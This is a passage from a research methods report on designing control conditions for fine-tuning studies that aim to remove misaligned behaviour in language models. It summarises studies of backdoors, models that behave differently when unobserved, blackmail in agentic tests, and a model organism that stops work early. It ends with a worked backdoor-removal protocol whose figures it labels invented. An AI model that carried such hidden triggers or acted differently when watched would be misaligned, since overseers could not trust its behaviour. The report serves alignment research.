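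After ACT, Gemma followed wrong cues on 24.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Harmless fine-tuning raised this to 33.0%, which looks like a relapse of more than a third of the original improvement. But the same fine-tuning raised cue following in the original Gemma from 49.0% to 58.9%. So

effect lost = (33.0 − 24.1) − (58.9 − 49.0) = 8.9 − 9.9 = −1.0 point

The gap between the two models was 24.9 points before the fine-tuning and 25.9 points after, so ACT's effect lasted. The harmless data made both models more suggestible. The next table shows the same calculation for every method. A negative share means the gap grew. The shares are averages over three runs, so they don't exactly match the rounded rates.

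| Model and method | Before | After | Share of improvement lost | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0% | 58.9% | | |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6% | 18.5% | 19% | −8% |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1% | 33.0% | 36% | −4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7% | 36.3% | 45% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1% | 19.9% | 27% | 2% |
| Llama, original | 55.5% | 69.9% | | |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0% | 49.2% | 67% | −7% |
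| Llama, ACT | 23.6% | 43.4% | 62% | 16% |
| Llama, AttCT | 27.4% | 42.7% | 54% | 3% |
| Llama, RMCT | 4.2% | 19.2% | 29% | 1% |

Every corrected value for Gemma is within the noise between runs. Llama's largest corrected loss, 16% for ACT, was positive in all three runs, but zero is within its margin of error.

The correction assumes that the same training adds the same number of points to every model, which may not be true of a model that starts near zero. Measured by odds, Llama did relapse after RMCT, since its odds of following a wrong cue rose about fivefold while the original Llama's nearly doubled. The result also doesn't extend to all the cues that were absent from training. On those, Gemma lost 42% of ACT's improvement and 50% of AttCT's even after the correction, although these improvements were only six or seven points. A run of 125 steps is also short and might miss a slower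 loss.

The first six rows of the table below concern attribution, and the last four concern durability. In the durability rows, the control text is the text used for the later training. The verdicts on the two Qwen models are based on single runs. The last verdict applies only to the cue that appeared in training.

| Study | Intervention | Control text | Result in each arm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
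| Tice and colleagues | Documents about aligned AIs | Ordinary pretraining text | Misaligned choices: treated 9%, control 45% | Holds |
| OpenAI | Documents about aligned AIs | None | Chat tests: equal to or better than no documents; agentic tests: no clear difference; control absent | No such control |
| De la Fuente and Conmy | Maths answers with a stated rule | The same answers with a neutral sentence | Boxed answers outside maths, from 10.3% with examples alone: treated 94.5%, control 62.5% | Partly holds |
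| Kutasov and colleagues | Ethical advice with rewritten answers | Ethical advice without the rewriting | Misaligned actions, from 22%: treated 1%, control 19% | Holds |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents and stories about good AI behaviour | None | Blackmail: 65% without documents, 19% with them; control absent | No such control |
| Gupta and colleagues | BCT | The same training without cues | Trained cue: Gemma, from 49%, treated 12%, control 24%; Llama, from 56%, treated 35%, control 59% | Partly holds |
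| De la Fuente and Conmy | SFT on a philosophy of impermanence | Generic instructions answered by Qwen | Up to 88% of the improvement lost | Does not hold |
| De la Fuente and Conmy | Model-Spec Midtraining, then the same SFT | Generic instructions answered by Qwen | Up to 39% of the improvement lost | Holds |
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about aligned AIs | Python exercises and multiple-choice questions | Treated and ordinary models both stayed near their earlier rates | Holds |
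| Gupta and colleagues | Four kinds of consistency training | General instruction data | Corrected loss: −8% to 3% in Gemma, −7% to 16% in Llama | Holds |

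## Standards for control conditions

Whether a fine-tuning experiment needs an attribution control, trained on unrelated text, depends on what the experiment is meant to show. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate claims about misaligned models by the evidence they require. Showing that a model behaves badly takes a defined test and a measured rate. Showing that the behaviour does harm takes evidence from realistic settings. Explaining why it happens takes experiments that could rule out other causes. Crediting a change in behaviour to the content of a training set is a causal explanation, so it needs the control.

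Each standard below has a named source or the label "proposed here".

### A ladder of controls

The table lists six controls, from least to most similar to the treatment. The more a control has in common with the treatment, the fewer explanations remain for a difference in their results. Published studies have used all six, but the ordering is this report's proposal.

| Control | Explanation it tests | Main weakness |
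|---|---|---|
| No training | The rate varies between test sessions | Cannot detect washout |
| Random weight change of equal size | Any change of that size has this effect | Often breaks the model |
| Scrambled text | Training on any words has this effect | May teach broken grammar |
| Encyclopedia text | Training on any coherent text has this effect | Lacks the chat format |
| Ordinary instructions and answers | Practice as an assistant has this effect | May contain the good behaviour under test |
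| Same prompts, format and length, different content | The prompts, format or length have this effect | Takes the most work to build |

Researchers should retest the untrained copy of the model in the same session as the treated one (proposed here). When de la Fuente and Conmy did this, one of their apparent differences almost vanished.

A random weight change is a good control for measurements of the weights but a poor one for measurements of behaviour. A model as damaged as the one Altaf altered this way may stop showing a behaviour only because it has lost the ability to produce it.

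Few studies need all six controls. For a claim about content, the matched control matters most. We propose encyclopedia text as a second control because it contains no assistant behaviour.

### Four texts and the shape of an update

Altaf used most of this ladder to test whether alignment training changes a model's weights in a distinctive way. An earlier paper had found that post-training barely changes the effective rank of the weights, roughly the number of independent directions they use, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial.

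Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on 10,000 Alpaca examples. Other copies trained on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, or on Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. One measure of each update was its stable rank:

stable rank = sum of all squared singular values ÷ largest squared singular value

A singular value is the strength of the update in one of its independent directions. If ten directions are equally strong, the stable rank is 10, and if one dominates, it is close to 1. The table gives the stable rank as a share of the maximum possible.

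| Update | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Random numbers | 0.436 | 0.354 |

The Alpaca update looks highly structured when compared only with random numbers, but that comparison doesn't show that alignment training caused the structure. Training on Wikipedia and code produced nearly the same value in Qwen, and in SmolLM2 the Alpaca value fell between theirs. Changing the seed moved these values by at most 0.0014, so the differences in SmolLM2 are real, but they don't set instruction data apart from the other data. Training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated update, which Altaf cannot explain.

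The half-swapped preference data also left the shape of the update almost unchanged, but the direction was more informative. Two runs on real preferences had a cosine similarity of 0.084, against 0.040 between a real run and the half-swapped one. This is weak evidence because there was only one half-swapped run, but it suggests that a control can closely match the treatment on one measure and differ on another.

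Altaf gave each run of a model about the same number of tokens. Python files are longer than Alpaca answers, so Qwen's code run made about 680 updates and its Alpaca run 1,840. Another code run matched the Alpaca run's number of updates, which took more than twice as many tokens. The total change in the weights was 10.4 for Alpaca, 6.3 for code with matched tokens and 10.1 for code with matched updates. SmolLM2 showed the same pattern, so the number of updates seems to have affected how far the weights moved more than the number of tokens did.

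Both models are small, and no run was repeated more than once. The Alpaca runs computed the loss only on answers, while the Wikipedia and code runs computed it on every token. Most importantly for washout, Altaf measured the shape of the updates, not how much each text erodes a planted behaviour. A natural next experiment would be to fine-tune a backdoored model on the same four texts.

### A placebo adapter

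*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) used a closely matched control, though it studied code repair rather than alignment. The treatment was a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, trained on 1,964 examples that each paired a task and a failed program with information about the error. The placebo adapter was trained on the same error information, reassigned so that none of it stayed with its original task. Both adapters were trained with the same settings for 491 updates.

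The model then had four attempts at each of 40 difficult tasks. It solved 8 without an adapter, 8 with the treated adapter and 10 with the placebo. İşcan had preregistered that the treated adapter must solve at least four more tasks than each of the other two arms, but it exceeded neither by that margin.

A second experiment supplied the error information in the prompt. The model solved 10 tasks with a system that updated itself during the run and 7 with a frozen version. The difference met the registered threshold of three tasks but was not statistically significant. However, the model solved 12 tasks with a placebo prompt that kept the layout but omitted the facts about the error. Without this placebo, the self-updating system could have appeared modestly successful.

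İşcan also checked that the treated adapter was working. With the same random seed, the output had to change when the adapter was on and return exactly to the original when it was off. To limit forgetting, İşcan required that the treated adapter solve at most two fewer of 12 other tasks than the plain model. The adapter solved 4 and the plain model solved 3. The pilot had shown that the placebo prompt omitted the task itself, which would have made it far too easy to beat.

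Researchers running attribution studies should confirm that training took effect in every arm and read a sample of the control data themselves. In Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights at low precision, 77–98% of the weights never changed. A null result is easier to interpret after such checks. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, harmful data hardly affected Qwen3.8-27B, with an average shift of 0.001. The researchers confirmed that its adapters had trained properly and were active, so the explanation may instead be that LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers.

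### What to match, and in what order

Two training runs can differ in tokens, updates, learning rate, trainable weights, distance moved, answer length and the author of the answers. Researchers can't always make all of these equal. In one pass through a dataset,

tokens = number of examples × average length

updates = number of examples ÷ batch size

If the control's examples are twice as long as the treatment's, training on the same number of examples gives both conditions the same number of updates but gives the control twice as many tokens. Halving the number of control examples equalises the tokens but also halves the control's updates. Researchers can restore the number of updates by halving the control's batch size, but this makes each update noisier.

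The distance the weights move is harder to match because it depends on the size of the gradients the text produces. Matching it requires changing the learning rate or the number of updates. It could also remove part of the effect under study, because content can work by moving the weights further.

The order of priority below is proposed here. The last column gives the origin of each individual rule.

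| Priority | Match | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting model, trainable weights and optimiser | Always possible, and all three affect forgetting | *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* |
| 2 | Author of the answers | Another author can bring other values or damage reasoning | Casademunt and colleagues |
| 3 | Answer length and format | Longer answers provide more training | Rao and colleagues |
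| 4 | Updates and learning rate | Both strongly affect washout | Yoon and colleagues for updates; *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* for learning rate |
| 5 | Tokens that count towards the loss | Total tokens can hide a difference | Proposed here |
| Report only | Distance moved | It may be part of the treatment's effect | Proposed here |

Researchers need to check which model their starting model descends from. Altaf found that a public OLMo 2 model did not descend from the main release of its base model, although that would be the natural assumption. The similarity between the two sets of weights was zero.

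Choosing the control data carefully solves most of the other problems. If the control reuses the treatment's prompts, with answers of the same length by the same author, the two runs will have nearly equal numbers of tokens and updates. Almost all the controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reused the prompts. The secure code control did not, and it was also the one that shifted Ministral, although this may be a coincidence.

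*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) keeps the answers and changes the prompts instead. The researchers took 100 harmless Alpaca examples and rewrote each instruction in four ways, each more likely than the last to make the model refuse. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 6% of the mildest rewrites and 88% of the strongest. They then trained it to give the original harmless answers. Its harm score was 1.01 before training. After training, it was 1.00 with the original instructions, 1.07 with the mildest rewrites and 2.03 with the strongest. The answers were identical, so their length, author and content can't explain the increase.

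If the control uses encyclopedia text, researchers can cut articles into passages as long as the treatment's examples, so that both the number of tokens and the number of updates match (proposed here). They can also exclude the opening of each passage from the loss, just as SFT usually excludes the prompt. With shorter code excerpts, Altaf would probably not have had to choose between two imperfect matches.

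### Tuning the control as hard as the treatment

Researchers often try several settings for a treatment and keep the best. If the control gets a single run, the comparison favours the treatment even when its content does nothing. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten runs will beat a single run by about 8 points on average by chance.

We propose giving the control the same number of trials as the intervention, over the same range of settings, and choosing the best trial by the same rule. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a suitable rule, which selects the most honest checkpoint that retains at least 95% of the original model's general ability. Under this rule, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one training method and to 0.70 with another. Applying the same rule to a control would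 show how much of such a gain comes from selection.

Using identical settings for the treatment and control isolates the effect of the content. Tuning each separately shows whether the treatment beats the best that unrelated text can do, which matters more for recommending a method. The learning rate strongly affected how quickly pirate training removed backdoors, so the two comparisons can easily disagree. A full study should report both (proposed here).

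Once tuning is over, researchers should train new copies with fresh seeds and test them on fresh prompts. İşcan similarly counts an effect found during exploration only if it appears again with new seeds and new outputs.

### Measuring the difference

Researchers should measure both arms at the same steps throughout training, because backdoors can disappear and return. Yoon and colleagues reported the peak, which makes sense when trying to recover knowledge, but reporting the lowest point in a removal experiment would overstate the treatment's effect. Researchers should choose the reporting step in advance and publish the whole curve (proposed here).

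The number of seeds determines how precisely a study can estimate the specific effect. If both arms vary by the same standard deviation s and each has n runs, the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by about

t × s × √(2/n)

where t comes from a standard statistical table. If s is 5 points, this margin is about 11 points with three runs per arm, 7 with five and 5 with ten. Cao and colleagues' three Alpaca runs on Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. If both arms varied that much, three runs each would leave a margin of about 28 points.

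This report proposes a minimum of three training runs per arm, and preferably five. Each run counts as one observation, no matter how many prompts the resulting model answers. The uncertainty intervals in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reflect variation from the choice of test questions but not variation between runs.

Studies should report an uncertainty interval for the difference between the treated model and the control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this. It compares Qwen3.5-9B with a control version fine-tuned on data containing no harmful examples and a treated version fine-tuned entirely on harmful ones. On questions about self-interest, the original model gave the aligned answer 95.6% of the time, the control 96.6% and the treated version 84.5%. The effect specific to the harmful examples is the difference between the two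 fine-tuned versions, which was 12 points, with an interval of 8 to 17.

On questions about accepting human oversight, the three rates were 91.4%, 88.5% and 85.8%. About half of the decline also occurred with harmless data, and the paper treats this result as only suggestive.

The same judge should score every arm without being told which arm an answer came from (proposed here). Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored a fixed set of answers with different judges and cutoffs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Changing the judge between arms could therefore create an apparent effect where none exists.

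Both arms also need a limit on capability loss. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* flags any model whose capability falls by more than 5 points while its misalignment rises. Researchers should test written answers as well, because in that study Qwen3-8B's coherence rate fell by 26.5 points while its capability score rose by 1.

Enough of the behaviour must remain after control training for the treatment to reduce it further. A workable rule, proposed here, is that the behaviour's rate after control training should be at least twice the smallest effect worth detecting. If that effect is 10 percentage points, the rate should be at least 20%.

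### Recovery and later training

A recovery attempt tests whether a removed behaviour is still in the weights. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* offers a template for this test, although no behaviour had been removed from its organisms. The researchers trained each of the five organisms on 450 blatant examples of its hidden behaviour, allowing only 5% of the parameters to change. Each organism learned to show the behaviour openly faster than its paired control model.

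We propose repeating the same comparison after a removal treatment to see whether the model still has a head start. Researchers should test several fractions of the parameters allowed to change. For the organism that stopped work early, the gap was largest when 10–50% could change, so testing only one fraction could make a suppressed behaviour look erased.

A durability test needs an untreated comparison, as in the studies by Tice and colleagues and by Gupta, Zhang and Jin.

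The later training text can be somewhat related to the behaviour. Glass and colleagues argue that unrelated training would put no pressure on the behaviour and so would not really test its resilience. A few examples that oppose the behaviour, like those in their datasets, therefore suit a test of durability under ordinary use, but they could bias an attribution control. We propose removing such examples from attribution controls and reporting how many remain in durability tests.

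### What counts as no difference

The treated adapter may still have had an effect despite İşcan's 8–8 tie. Four tasks succeeded only with it and four only without it. A rough 95% interval for its effect, based on those counts, runs from 14 percentage points worse to 14 points better. İşcan therefore does not claim that the arms are equivalent.

To claim that two arms do not differ, researchers need to decide beforehand on the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Suppose they choose 10 points. An interval from −4 to 8 then supports "no difference", because every value in it is too small to matter. An interval from −5 to 25 is inconclusive, and one from 2 to 8 shows a real but negligible effect. These rules are this report's own proposal, but they follow the same logic as equivalence trials in medicine.

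If the control removes nearly all of the backdoor behaviour, the interval for the difference between treatment and control may fit inside the 10-point margin regardless of how the treatment would affect a sturdier backdoor. This floor effect can produce a false finding of equivalence, so the requirement that the control leave enough of the behaviour comes first.

### Objections to these standards

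Critics can fairly say that no text is neutral, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* calls the control "a graded quantity, not a floor". Bakman and colleagues made models misaligned by fine-tuning them on good advice that was wrong in a different context. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on two harmless datasets, one of unpopular tastes in art and design and one of answers about excrement, and found misalignment rates of 5.9% and 4.5% respectively.

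This objection changes what a control can establish, but controls are still useful. A specific effect is always relative to a particular control text, so researchers should name that text when they report the effect. If they use two controls, the range between the results is part of the finding (proposed here).

A control can also overcorrect if it shares some of the treatment's active ingredient, as Alpaca may when the treatment is honesty training. Encyclopedia text avoids that problem but rules out fewer alternative explanations. Using both usually gives a high and a low estimate of the treatment's effect, although neither is a strict limit because unrelated text can also strengthen a behaviour.

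The compute needed for extra runs is a real obstacle for large models, but less so for small ones. Altaf's SFT, Wikipedia and code runs took between 1.3 and 3.7 hours each on a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that repeating all 104 combinations with several seeds would have taken substantially more compute. But a team with enough compute for six runs will learn more about attribution from three treated models and three controls than from six variants of the treatment. A large survey can repeat only the combinations its main claim depends on (proposed here).

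Another concern is that strict standards could delay action on serious risks, as calls for more evidence once delayed tobacco regulation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues reply that preliminary results can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as researchers don't present them as settled.

### Minimum and full versions

The minimum standard for any intervention requires three runs per arm, the same measurement steps in both arms, and a capability limit in both arms. The full standard requires five runs per arm, equal tuning, an attempt to recover anything the intervention removed, and later training with an untreated comparison. The table lists the additional requirements for each kind of intervention. This report proposes these combinations of requirements.

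| Intervention | Minimum control | The full version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor removal | Ordinary answers without the trigger | Pirate training, and ordinary answers with the trigger |
| Honesty training | Ordinary answers by the same author, and a check that the hidden behaviour remains | A model with nothing to confess, and a second, sturdier organism |
| Reversing emergent misalignment | Encyclopedia passages of matched length | Ordinary answers by two authors, and test prompts that resemble the bad data |
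| Unlearning | Training on the retain set alone | A model that never saw the forget set, and relearning on both related and unrelated text |
| Testing whether a dataset weakens refusals | A second harmless dataset | The same prompts with different answers, and several learning rates |
| Added alignment training | Documents of the same style and length on another subject | Documents that show the opposite behaviour |

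Where possible, the full version should also vary the share of treatment examples while holding the total amount of training fixed (proposed here). If the content matters, the effect should generally change with that share.

### A worked protocol

The numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to know whether a backdoored model loses its backdoor after reading that an AI should behave the same whether or not anyone is watching.

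1. The team registers its claim, a smallest effect of interest of 10 points, and step 200 as the reporting point. The backdoor fires on 98% of triggered prompts and the model scores 60% in maths. The lowest acceptable maths score is 57%, which is 95% of the original.
2. The model as it was before the backdoor writes answers to 2,000 ordinary questions. In the treatment, each answer ends with a short paragraph about behaving the same when unobserved. In the matched control, it ends with a paragraph of equal length that recommends further reading. A second control uses encyclopedia passages of the same total length.
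3. The team searches both control sets for the trigger and for any mention of observation, and reads 100 examples from each.
4. Each arm gets four trial runs at the same four learning rates. The same rate turns out best for all three arms.
5. The team trains five new copies per arm with fresh seeds, confirms that their weights changed, and tests them every 20 steps on new prompts.
6. All the copies, and five copies of the untreated organism, then train for another 200 steps on questions about cookery.
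7. Finally, the team trains copies of the treated models, saved before the cookery training, on 50 examples of the backdoor. It does the same with a model that never had the backdoor.

| Arm | Backdoor rate | Maths score | Backdoor rate after cookery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 98% | 60% | 71% |
| Encyclopedia text | 83% | 59% | 66% |
| Matched control | 58% | 58% | 49% |
| Treatment | 24% | 58% | 33% |

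Backdoor rates are 18%, 22%, 22%, 27% and 31% in the five treated models and 52%, 55%, 56%, 61% and 66% in the matched controls. Using the matched controls for comparison, the generic effect is 40 percentage points and the specific effect is 34, with a 95% interval of about 26 to 42. The specific effect is clear but makes up only 46% of the total effect, so the claim partly holds.

With encyclopedia text as the only control, the specific effect would have been 59 of the 74 points, easily enough to support the claim. The matched control shows that 25 of those points came from ordinary answers with an irrelevant ending. Those answers may have worked simply by pulling the model back towards the model that wrote them.

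After the cookery training, the treated models' backdoor rate rises by 9 points and the untreated organism's rate drops by 27. The gap between them shrinks from 74 points to 38, so the treatment has lost almost half of its effect. The relapse would look small from the treated models' rate alone. The gap between the treated models and the matched controls also shrinks, from 34 points to 16.

After 20 steps of the recovery attempt, the backdoor fires on 85% of triggered prompts in the treated models, compared with 10% in the model that never had it. The team can report that the paragraph about observation helped suppress the backdoor, but not that the paragraph erased it.
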